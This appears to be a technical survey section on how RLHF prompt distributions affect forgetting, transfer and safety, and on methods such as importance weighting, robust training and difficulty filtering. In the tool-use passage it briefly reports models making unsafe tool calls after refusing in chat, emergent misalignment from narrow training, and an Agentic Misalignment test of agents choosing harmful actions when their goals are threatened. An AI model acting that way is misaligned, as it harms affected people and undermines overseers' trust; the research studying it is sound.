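Suppose the support assistant has one parameter and chooses between two responses, which the reference policy finds equally likely. On every prompt in the dataset, one response has a reward 0.2 higher than the other, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy raises the log odds of that response to 0.2, for a probability of 0.55 and a KL divergence of 0.005. On a kind of prompt missing from the dataset, suppose the same parameter has 20 times the effect on the log odds. The log odds there rise to 4, which gives one response a probability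 of 0.98 and a divergence of 0.60. If that response has a reward of 0 and the other has a reward of 1, the average reward on these prompts falls from 0.50 to 0.02. The logged divergence is still 0.005 because it covers only prompts in the dataset.

A guarantee requires measuring the divergence on the prompts of interest. For scores between 0 and 1, *TMS* (2026) proves that the expected score on any distribution of prompts $\rho_{\text{eval}}$ changes by at most

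$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_{\text{eval}}}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)}.$$

In the example, this bound allows a change of 0.10 on the training prompts. It allows 1.10 on the missing kind, which excludes no possible change. Developers can estimate the divergence on any prompts they have, without labels or a reward model. However, the bound is uninformative when the divergence exceeds 0.5 nats on every prompt, and Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 to 10 nats. A large divergence doesn't imply a loss of skill, since a policy can change its wording completely and still be correct.

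### RL's razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that a model's KL divergence from the original model on a new task predicted how much it forgot elsewhere. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models on the same prompts, some with SFT and some with GRPO. The GRPO runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, truthfulness and programming.

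With reinforcement learning, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the models improved at the new task. Those scores fell substantially when SFT brought the models to similar accuracy. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in the benchmark scores.

To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built an experiment small enough to run to completion. They trained a simple network to classify pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only on digits. During fine-tuning, any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so many policies could solve the task perfectly. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

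A quadratic curve in the KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fit models from both training methods. Measures of change in the network's weights or internal activations accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%. The best predictor was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which averages over the original model's responses. The penalty in $J$ uses the opposite direction, which accounted for 93% in the digit experiment.

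For the digit task, it was possible to calculate which perfectly accurate labels would change the network least. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The prompts were the same and only the labels differed, so the reduction in forgetting came from the choice of answers.

Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model because it strengthens responses the model already gives. In a comparison of four training objectives on the chemistry task, the two that used the model's own samples kept it closer to its starting point than the two that used fixed responses. Whether an objective also learned from wrong answers made little difference. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under restrictive conditions, training with a 0-or-1 reward converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting point. They do not prove that staying close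 on the training prompts preserves answers on other prompts.

### Where the regularity fails

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why larger divergences on a new task damage old skills, and that they haven't tested the largest models. Their comparisons also used the same prompts within each task, so the results don't show that two training sets that produce the same divergence would cause the same amount of forgetting.

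*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested whether policies that move further during training forget more, using two datasets and models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, policies that moved further forgot moderately more about mathematics and following instructions. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, they often forgot less about following instructions. Each correlation rests on only six runs, so the reversal may be noise, but it shows how much the evidence depends on the dataset.

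*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) measured drift differently, by comparing samples of the models' responses. Two policies drifted by almost the same amount, but the one trained on fixed examples kept about 83% of its earlier performance, while the one trained on a teacher's feedback on its own responses kept 95%. The experiment was small and used a different measure, so it mainly suggests that the size of the drift doesn't fully explain forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) still states the relationship between drift and forgetting as an assumption and derives further theoretical results about forgetting from it.

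Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a more direct challenge in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained models that process images and text on five tasks in turn, all from datasets released in 2025, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused serious forgetting of the earlier tasks. Luo and colleagues suspect that previous studies found less forgetting because their tasks were older or too similar, so pretraining might already have covered them. Each new task changed the prompts, the correct answers and how the training scored answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

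GRPO's KL penalty did not reduce the forgetting and made the models worse at learning new tasks. Luo and colleagues argue that the penalty covers the wrong prompts, since it applies to the current task while the harm occurs on earlier ones. They prove a bound that uses the earlier task's prompts. If $\bar D$ is the average divergence per token from the old policy to the new one, responses have at most $H$ tokens, and rewards for the same prompt differ by at most $B$, the average reward on the old task changes by at most

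$$B\sqrt{\frac{H\bar D}{2}}.$$

With $B = 1$ and responses of 500 tokens, even 0.001 nats per token allows a change of 0.5. The current task's prompts can stand in for the old ones only if the two sets are similar enough.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that the KL penalty mattered little, although their models forgot much less. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety datasets. GRPO gave similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting with the penalty ($\beta = 0.05$) and without it, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they attribute the low forgetting to training on the model's own responses. Luo and colleagues' models forgot despite this kind of training, so it evidently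 doesn't prevent forgetting on every sequence of tasks.

### Adding a second distribution to the objective

InstructGPT's reward for predicting pretraining documents was an early remedy that doesn't rely on the RLHF prompts. Lambert writes this as an extra term in the objective. In the notation used here,

$$J_{\text{mix}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\log\pi(z),$$

where $z$ is a document, $D_{\text{pre}}$ is the distribution of pretraining text, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term. The expected log-probability equals a constant minus $\mathrm{KL}(D_{\text{pre}}\|\pi)$. The objective therefore has two divergence penalties, one on the RLHF prompts and one on documents. The second compares the policy with the text itself and not with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

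Suppose that, in the example at the start of this section, each document contains a choice that is as sensitive to the parameter as the missing prompts, and that both continuations are equally common. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the best policy then gives the wrong response on the missing prompts a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.98. But the probability of the better response on the training prompts also falls, from 0.55 to 0.51.

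The remedy works only to the extent that the documents require the same abilities as the missing prompts. Pretraining text is well suited to protecting general knowledge and reading. It probably contains few examples of behaviors learned in fine-tuning, such as when to refuse a request, so it protects those less.

Luo and colleagues tried to protect earlier tasks without storing data from them. Their method records which parameters moved most during each task, then penalizes further changes to those parameters. This reduced forgetting in their experiments, but it depends on the assumption that the old answers are most sensitive to the parameters that moved most.

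### Transfer to other subjects

The studies described so far test whether training damages what a model could already do, while others test whether the benefits of preference training extend to new kinds of prompts.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts and then tested it on news articles (*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, 2023). GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than a reference summary. RLHF scored higher than SFT on both kinds of text, and both methods' scores fell by similar amounts on news. The reward model predicted 71.6% of human choices between news summaries, compared with 75.8% for Reddit, so reward errors on news probably weren't the main cause of the drop.

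In a test of existing instruction-following models, the model trained with RLHF kept much more of its performance than the SFT model on instructions with several steps that build on each other. Only the test prompts and their reference answers changed for each model, but the RLHF and SFT models also differed in their training responses and training signals.

RLHF made the summaries less varied. When Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, those from the RLHF policy were much more alike on two of three measures. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. In their runs, a higher $\beta$ lowered both quality and variety, although it might be expected to restore variety by pulling the best policy towards the reference. The best policy can't behave this way at every $\beta$, because it approaches the reference as $\beta$ grows, so the result probably reflects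 how training proceeded at the values they tried.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the Reddit-to-news test with newer models and more training methods. The table shows how often a judge model preferred Llama 3.1 8B's summary to the reference summary. KTO, a relative of DPO, learns from single responses marked good or bad.

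| Training | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| SFT, then KTO, on Reddit | 81.1 | 51.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO, on Reddit | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| SFT on Reddit and news, then KTO on Reddit | 60.9 | 55.4 |
| SFT, then KTO, on synthetic news preferences | 95.4 | 83.0 |

The untrained model already scored 29 points lower on news than on Reddit, and the gap after KTO was 30 points, so gains measure transfer better than the gap does. Compared with SFT on Reddit alone, KTO added 21 points on Reddit and 15 on news, while GRPO added 3 on Reddit and 23 on news. Training on preferences about Reddit summaries therefore improved news summaries too, but how much depended heavily on the training method.

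Including news in the SFT stage changed both the prompts and the example responses, while the preferences still came from Reddit. The news score rose by 4 points, but the Reddit score fell by 20.

The last row changes the prompts, responses and labels together. For each news article, a larger model wrote a summary, which the dataset marked as better than the human-written one. In the test, another model judged whether the policy's summary was better than the human-written one. Some of the large gain may therefore come from training on nearly the same comparison that the test uses. The synthetic preferences also made the policy's outputs much less varied.

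For tasks with checkable answers, transfer seems to depend on the subject. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training on puzzles gave about 30% accuracy on the puzzle test, while training on the other subjects improved that score little or not at all. Logic also benefited little from training on other subjects. The paper suggests, as an explanation, that pretraining data contained too few examples of puzzles and logic. Correct responses also look different from one subject to another, so the differences in transfer can't be attributed to the prompts alone.

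*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents in one simulated environment and ranked them on others. With one starting policy, training in a science laboratory gave the best or joint-best results on household chores, online shopping and a box-pushing puzzle. But some rankings changed with the starting policy. Agents trained on the puzzle did better at shopping than agents trained on chores when both started from this policy, but the two tied when they started from an earlier one. Each environment has its own prompts, actions and rewards, so these results don't isolate the effect of the prompts.

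Lambert describes a cleaner case from a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues. Models learned to navigate using absolute directions such as north and were then tested with relative ones such as left. Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy under the new rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, whereas SFT reduced it to 1.3%. Both methods were tested on the same rule change, so the difference comes from the training method.

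A model's internal activations can help predict which prompts training will affect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studies models that learn harmful behaviour from narrow training data, such as insecure code, and then show it on unrelated prompts. It measures, before fine-tuning, how far each test prompt's activations lie from the average for the training prompts. When the same fine-tuned model was given different test prompts, it was less likely to misbehave on those further from that average. If the effects of safety training spread in the same way, they would be weakest on the prompts least like those in the dataset.

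### From chat to tool use

Tool use is an important case because many preference datasets consist of conversations, while developers increasingly deploy models as agents. An agent can, for example, send money or retrieve a patient's record by issuing tool calls, which are structured commands to other software.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in chat also avoid carrying it out with tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each with one chat version and two versions that made tools available. They used twenty fixed rules to flag unsafe tool calls, such as those that lacked a required approval. The first two columns of figures come from the paper, and the last follows from its overall rates.

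| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call if refused in chat | Unsafe call if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat made an unsafe call less likely in every model, but the difference was small for Qwen. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rates don't show better judgement. Adding safety reminders to the instructions reduced the rate of unsafe calls among refused requests from 63% to 39% for Qwen and from 25% to 3% for Gemma.

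Gupta and colleagues also found that an activation pattern associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented some of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model then called no tool. The weaker pattern therefore seems to explain part of the gap.

Gupta and colleagues trained no models, so their results can't show that chat-only training data caused the gap. The versions with tools also name specific tools, so the wording changed along with the available actions. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also compares a chatbot with an agent that has tools, and reports cases in which a model wrote a refusal but made the prohibited call anyway, which a test of the text alone would have counted as safe.

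Chat-like training can nevertheless improve how agents behave. *SIGMA* (2026) generates single-turn conversations about ethical dilemmas, along with rubrics for grading the answers, from a written specification of how the model should act. Training on these conversations, by SFT or reinforcement learning, made models safer in multi-turn agentic tests. It worked better than two established methods and, on one test, better than SFT on a carefully selected safety dataset. The prompts, responses and grading criteria all differed between these methods, so *SIGMA* doesn't isolate the prompts' effect.

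The results also varied between agentic tests. Training with the rubric reward alone reduced harm on AgentHarm, which measures compliance with harmful requests. It didn't help on Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether agents choose harmful actions on their own when their goals are threatened. A developer who checked only the first test could wrongly conclude that the training had carried over to agents in general.

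## How can the prompt distribution be chosen or corrected?

Developers who suspect that their prompts are the wrong ones have several ways to change the distribution, and each needs different information.

| Method | Effect on the prompt distribution | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Reweights $\rho_{\text{train}}$ to match $\rho_{\text{use}}$ | A sample of the prompts in use |
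| Active selection | Moves $\rho_{\text{label}}$ towards prompts with uncertain rewards | A pool of unlabelled prompts |
| Robust training | Gives more weight to the prompts with the worst results | Known groups, or a limit on the shift |
| Generation and filtering | Changes $\rho_{\text{train}}$ as the policy learns | A reward that works on the new prompts |

### Weighting the prompts at hand

Importance weighting multiplies each prompt's score by the ratio of its share in use to its share in training:

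$$J_{\text{IW}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_{\text{train}}}\big[w(x)\,J_x(\pi)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{\rho_{\text{use}}(x)}{\rho_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

When each row is weighted by its prompt type's share in use divided by its share in training, the training share cancels, so the weighted training average is an unbiased estimate of the average in use. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains this for losses in general. For example, suppose users send the support assistant vague and clear requests equally often, but its dataset has 36 vague rows and 6 clear ones. Each vague row then gets a weight of 0.58 and each clear row a weight of 3.5, which brings the best single probability of asking from 0.828 back to 0.622. Developers can weight a reward model's loss or the DPO loss in the same way.

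Large weights make the estimate noisy. A weighted average over $n$ prompts is roughly as precise as a plain average over $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ prompts. Here $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is the square of the prompt factor in the bound of Tang and colleagues. If coding makes up 40% of use but 5% of 10,000 training prompts, the weighted sample is about as precise as 2,800 unweighted prompts. If coding makes up only 0.1% of training, about ten coding prompts each get a weight of 400, and the equivalent is about 62 unweighted prompts. Capping the weights at 50 would reduce the noise, but coding would then have about 8% of the total weight instead of 40%.

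Developers also need to know the ratio. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that they can estimate it from unlabelled samples of the target distribution, which for a deployed model means a log of user prompts. One way is to train a classifier to tell logged prompts from training prompts. If it was trained on equal numbers of each and gives a prompt a probability of 0.8 of coming from the log, the estimated weight is $0.8/0.2 = 4$. But a classifier that recognizes old training prompts by their phrasing will produce extreme weights for reasons unrelated to which answer is best. Theory is of limited help here, since much of it assumes that the ratio is bounded or exactly known, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

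Reweighting can't help with kinds of prompts that the dataset lacks. If 10% of users write in Spanish and every training prompt is in English, the Spanish prompts have $\rho_{\text{train}}(x) = 0$ and the ratio is undefined. The weighted objective then covers only the other 90% of use. Weighting also assumes that training and deployment differ only in their prompts. If the deployed model's users prefer shorter answers than the annotators did, the reward is wrong for them, and changing the mix of prompts won't correct it.

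Even correct importance weights can lose their effect during training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that in neural networks trained without regularization, the weights' influence faded over repeated passes through the data. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain theoretically why this happens when a model can classify all its training examples correctly. Some kinds of regularization partly restore the effect, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024).

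These results concern classifiers, but the DPO loss is also a classification loss. A flexible model trained for long enough can fit a row with weight 0.58 and a row with weight 3.5 equally well. Training for a single pass over the data usually ends before that point, so the weights should matter more in that case.

### Choosing which prompts to label

When developers can label only some of a large pool of prompts, picking which ones to label uniformly at random can leave a loss that doesn't shrink, as Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*.

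Their proof uses a pool of $N$ prompts with two responses each and a reward that is linear in two features. For each prompt, let $z$ be the features of the better response minus those of the worse one. On all prompts but one, $z = (1, 0)$. On the remaining prompt, which we call the informative one, $z = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true coefficients are $\theta^* = \alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the better response's reward is higher by $z^\top\theta^* = \alpha/2$ on every prompt. With $N = 1{,}000$, the proof sets $\alpha = 2\log 999 \approx 13.8$, so the difference is 6.9 and annotators choose the better response 99.9% of the time.

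In 500 uniform draws, the chance of never drawing the informative prompt is $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$. The other prompts give information about only the first coefficient. If all 500 labels also favour the better response, the best-fitting coefficients of length at most $\alpha$ are $(\alpha, 0)$. These rank the responses correctly on the other 999 prompts, but on the informative prompt they score the better response $\alpha/2 $ below the worse one. The policy therefore picks the worse response there and loses 6.9.

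The labels all agree with probability 0.61 as well, so both events happen together with probability 0.37. This is lower than in the theorem, which assumes far fewer draws than prompts. With 50 draws, the joint probability is 0.90. However, a learner that starts with both coefficients at zero and follows the gradient can fail even when the labels disagree. If the informative prompt is never drawn, the learner's second coefficient stays at zero, and any positive first coefficient gives the wrong answer on that prompt. After 500 draws, it fails with probability about 0.61.

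The size of the problem depends on how one measures loss. Das and colleagues use the loss on the worst prompt. If users send all 1,000 prompts equally often, a loss of 6.9 on one of them lowers the average reward by only 0.007, so the proof doesn't show that uniform sampling is bad for an objective that averages over prompts, like $J$. The result matters to developers who care about rare prompts, for example because a wrong answer to one would be dangerous.

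Their method, active preference optimization (APO), labels whatever would be most informative given the labels so far. A practical version starts with the matrix $V = \lambda I$, adds $zz^\top$ to it for each labelled pair, and picks the pairs with the largest uncertainty, $\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}$. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, labelling one ordinary prompt lowers the uncertainty from 1 to 0.71 for all the ordinary prompts, but only to 0.94 for the informative prompt. APO therefore labels the informative prompt first or second.

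Das and colleagues prove that with a closely related rule, the loss on the worst prompt shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ labels, up to logarithmic factors. The bound is loose when annotators are nearly certain, because it grows with the square root of a factor that is about a million in this example. Ignoring its other factors, the bound takes about 21,000 labels to fall below 6.9, although the pool has only 1,000 prompts.

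Das and colleagues tested APO in two experiments, using an existing model to supply the true rewards. In the first, they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, with 5,000 preference pairs available. A reward model trained on 5% of the pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. In the second, they trained Gemma 2B on single-turn HH-RLHF dialogues. The policy trained with labels for pairs chosen by APO beat the one trained with labels for random pairs by 60 to 40. They had added pairs with similar rewards to the HH-RLHF training pool to make careful selection more important.

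APO has to compute features for every candidate, and it ignores how often users send similar prompts. It can collect many labels for unusual prompts simply because they differ from the others. A reward model that can't fit every prompt would then fit the unusual ones better and the others worse.

### Training for the worst case

Developers who don't know $\rho_{\text{use}}$ can list the distributions they consider possible and maximize the score under the worst of them:

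$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\rho\,\in\,\mathcal U}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,J_x(\pi).$$

If the set $\mathcal U$ contains every mixture of some known groups, the minimum score over $\mathcal U$ is the score of the worst group. For a tabular policy, $\pi^*$ already gives every group its highest possible score, so it is also optimal for the worst case. With shared parameters, raising the worst group's score can lower the average.

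The table shows this for the support assistant, with the same rewards as before and $\beta = 1$.

| Policy | Probability of asking | $J$, vague | $J$, clear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Best average | 0.622 | 1.21 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Best worst case | 0.333 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Best worst case if clear rewards are 1 higher | 0.667 | 1.28 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

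The policy with the best worst-case score has a lower average score than the reference. A more basic problem is that the max-min objective depends on prompt offsets, which comparisons can't determine. In the last line, which reports scores under the original rewards, adding 1 to both rewards on the clear request changes no predicted preference. But it doubles the probability of asking, because the vague request becomes the worst one over a wider range of policies. Measuring each request's gain over the reference removes the offset, but in this example the best policy is then the reference itself, because any change hurts one of the requests.

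Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid the offset by applying the worst case to the DPO loss:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ \mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\,D_g),$$

where $D_g$ holds the comparisons from group $g$. The groups can be topics or sets of people. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, and each time it draws a comparison, it raises that group's weight by an amount that grows with the loss. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them in the update of the policy. (The method's abbreviation is also GRPO, but it has nothing to do with group relative policy optimization.)

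A group's loss can be high because its annotators disagree, even if the policy serves the group well. If they split almost evenly on every pair, the loss can't fall much below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on new data, and the algorithm may keep giving the group weight that could help other groups more.

In simulations with 300 comparisons, the method had a lower worst-group loss than both ordinary training and weighting by group size. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, weighting by size had no effect. Ramesh and colleagues also trained Gemma 2B on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Their method improved loss and accuracy for the country where the model performed worst, and narrowed the gap between countries. They acknowledge that the objective can be too conservative and offer a parameter for trading worst-case performance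 against average performance. They expect little benefit when the groups are balanced and equally difficult.

Often the groups are not labelled. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a classifier to split the training examples into two groups whose average returns differ as much as possible. PPO then maximizes the average return minus a multiple of the variance between the groups. Unlike a max-min objective, this can favour making the better group worse. If the groups score 1.2 and 0.4, the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16, so with a coefficient of 3 the objective is 0.32. Lowering the better group to 0.4 would remove the variance and raise the objective to 0.4.

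Zheng and colleagues also weaken the KL penalty on examples that the classifier assigns to the harder group. This makes $\beta$ vary between prompts, which would change the best policy even if the policy were tabular.

They trained Llama 2 7B and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of PPO with an ordinary KL penalty. On harmful requests, their method won 40.4% of comparisons and lost 25.9%. With the adaptive penalty alone, it won 31.1% and lost 30.1%, so most of the gain came from the variance term. On the training prompts, their method also had a higher mean reward than PPO, so it did not lower the average. But PPO's return had started to fall during training, so the difference may partly reflect their method's greater stability.

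### Allowing for nearby distributions

A third choice of $\mathcal U$ needs no groups. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) includes every distribution within a total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution, so at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability has moved. For each batch, the algorithm finds the worst weights within that distance and uses them in the update. In a batch of ten prompts with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it moves all the weight from the two highest-scoring prompts to the lowest-scoring one, whose weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

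The algorithm can only reweight prompts in the batch, so it can't prepare a policy for kinds of prompt that the dataset lacks. A prompt may also rank worst in its batch because of a wrong label or an offset in the reward.

Mandal and colleagues applied the idea to reward models, PPO and DPO, and trained Gemma 2B on the Unified-Feedback preference dataset. In the table, only the Unified-Feedback column uses test data from the same source as the training data.

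| $\varepsilon$ | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

For reward models, the gain at small $\varepsilon$ is about as large as the standard errors, and a larger $\varepsilon$ severely degrades performance. The average combines a rise from 66.8 to 71.4 in reasoning at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ with a fall from 45.0 to 42.5 on difficult chat prompts. Robust PPO raised the MT-Bench score from 59.9 to 61.6 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with a standard error of 1.0, but no other value of $\varepsilon$ raised it.

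DPO gained more, but its score also rose on Unified-Feedback, which protection against a shift can't explain because there was no shift. Perhaps training on this dataset works better when it concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. The best $\varepsilon$ also differs between the two tests from other sources, so developers would need some prompts from the target distribution to choose it. They could instead use those prompts to estimate importance weights.

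Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, consider the worst case over shifts in the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. Their main concern is a change in what people prefer, which reweighting the prompts cannot represent. This set of shifts is wider than one limited to prompts, so it protects against more, but it also includes changes in preference that may never occur.

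### Writing new prompts during training

All the methods so far use a fixed pool of prompts. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) adds prompts to the pool with a method called eva. It treats training as a game in which a creator writes prompts and a solver learns to answer them, maximizing $J$ over those prompts. Ideally, the creator would choose prompts with the largest regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the solver's reward.

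The best possible reward for a prompt is unknown, so eva scores each prompt using responses sampled from the solver. The score is the highest reward among several responses minus the average, or minus the lowest when training on responses collected in advance. If four responses have rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the prompt scores 0.4 or 0.8. Equal rewards give a score of zero. The method then draws prompts in proportion to their scores and has a language model write variations on them. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change its score, but random errors in the reward model can, so a prompt may score high only because of those errors.

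Ye and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on UltraFeedback prompts and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. With eva, the win rate rose from 51.6% to 60.1% for DPO and from 52.6% to 62.4% for RLOO, a reinforcement learning method. The RLOO results were comparable to ordinary training on six times as many human prompts. Because the test prompts are difficult, part of the gain may come from moving $\rho_{\text{train}}$ towards them. Eva also needs a reward for prompts that no annotator has seen. Ye and colleagues assume that their reward model is correct everywhere, but new prompts could lead the policy to responses that it scores incorrectly.

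### Filtering by difficulty

Other methods discard prompts that are currently too easy or too hard. They matter most for GRPO and its relatives, which sample a group of $G$ responses to each prompt. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) gives the usual formula for a response's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces it:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

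If every response to a prompt earns the same reward, the numerator of every advantage is zero, so the prompt contributes no reward gradient. (Code usually adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) A separate KL term in the loss still pulls the policy towards the reference on that prompt. If developers instead subtract the KL penalty from each response's reward, the totals usually differ, so the advantages aren't all zero.

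With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a prompt with success rate $p$ produces a uniform group, all correct or all wrong, with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At $G = 16$, this almost never happens when $p = 0.5$, but it happens 85% of the time when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. *DAPO* (2025), which introduces a variant of GRPO, reports that more and more prompts reach 100% accuracy during training, leaving fewer useful ones in each batch. It uses dynamic sampling to fix this, dropping uniform groups and drawing more prompts until the batch is full.

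The filter changes the mix of prompts considerably. If half the prompts have $p = 0.5$ and half have $p = 0.01$, the harder ones make up only 13% of what remains. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training towards prompts of medium difficulty, but the dropped groups had no reward gradient anyway. If a share $k$ of groups survives, the average gradient over the survivors is the original average divided by $k$, so its direction is the same. In a method without a KL term, such as DAPO, the filter therefore acts mainly like a larger batch and a larger step. With a KL term, it also removes the pull towards the reference on the dropped prompts, which changes the objective.

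The number of responses limits learning on hard prompts, so *Reinforce-Ada* samples more responses to harder prompts. For a prompt with $p = 0.01$, increasing the number of responses from 16 to 128 raises the chance of getting at least one correct answer from 15% to 72%.

The evidence on dynamic sampling is mixed. In *DAPO*'s experiments, training with it reached the same performance sooner. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which training without dynamic sampling did better, and each step with it required more compute. The paper suggests that dynamic sampling can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave the inferior ones. This explanation doesn't match the rule in *DAPO*, which keeps or drops all of a prompt's responses together, so the cause of the worse results remains unclear.

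### Dividing by the spread of rewards

The denominator of the advantage also changes the weights of prompts, though nobody sets those weights explicitly. For large groups and a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Ignoring clipping and differences in length, the update for a prompt is the gradient of its success rate divided by that number. Training then follows the gradient of

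$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[2\arcsin\sqrt{p(x)}\,\big] \quad\text{instead of}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[p(x)\big].$$

The table shows how much weight the gradient of each prompt's success rate receives, relative to a prompt with a success rate of 50%.

| Success rate | No division | Division, very large groups | Division, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 1 | 1.67 | 1.47 |
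| 1% or 99% | 1 | 5.03 | 1.93 |

Division favours the hardest and easiest prompts. Small groups limit this effect because these prompts often produce uniform groups. Without division, the relative weights of prompts do not depend on group size, because the rare successes on a hard prompt have large enough advantages to compensate for the many groups with no successes.

With a learned reward, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can also amplify noise. Two responses with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 get advantages of −1 and 1, the same as if their rewards were 0 and 1. A prompt whose responses are almost equally good therefore affects training as much as one with a clear winner.

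If the loss has a separate KL term, dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation also rescales $\beta$ by a different factor for each prompt, whereas dividing all rewards by one standard deviation rescales it by the same factor everywhere. The standard deviation is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and 0.1 at 99%, so the KL penalty is effectively five times weaker on the easier prompt. This would affect even a tabular policy.

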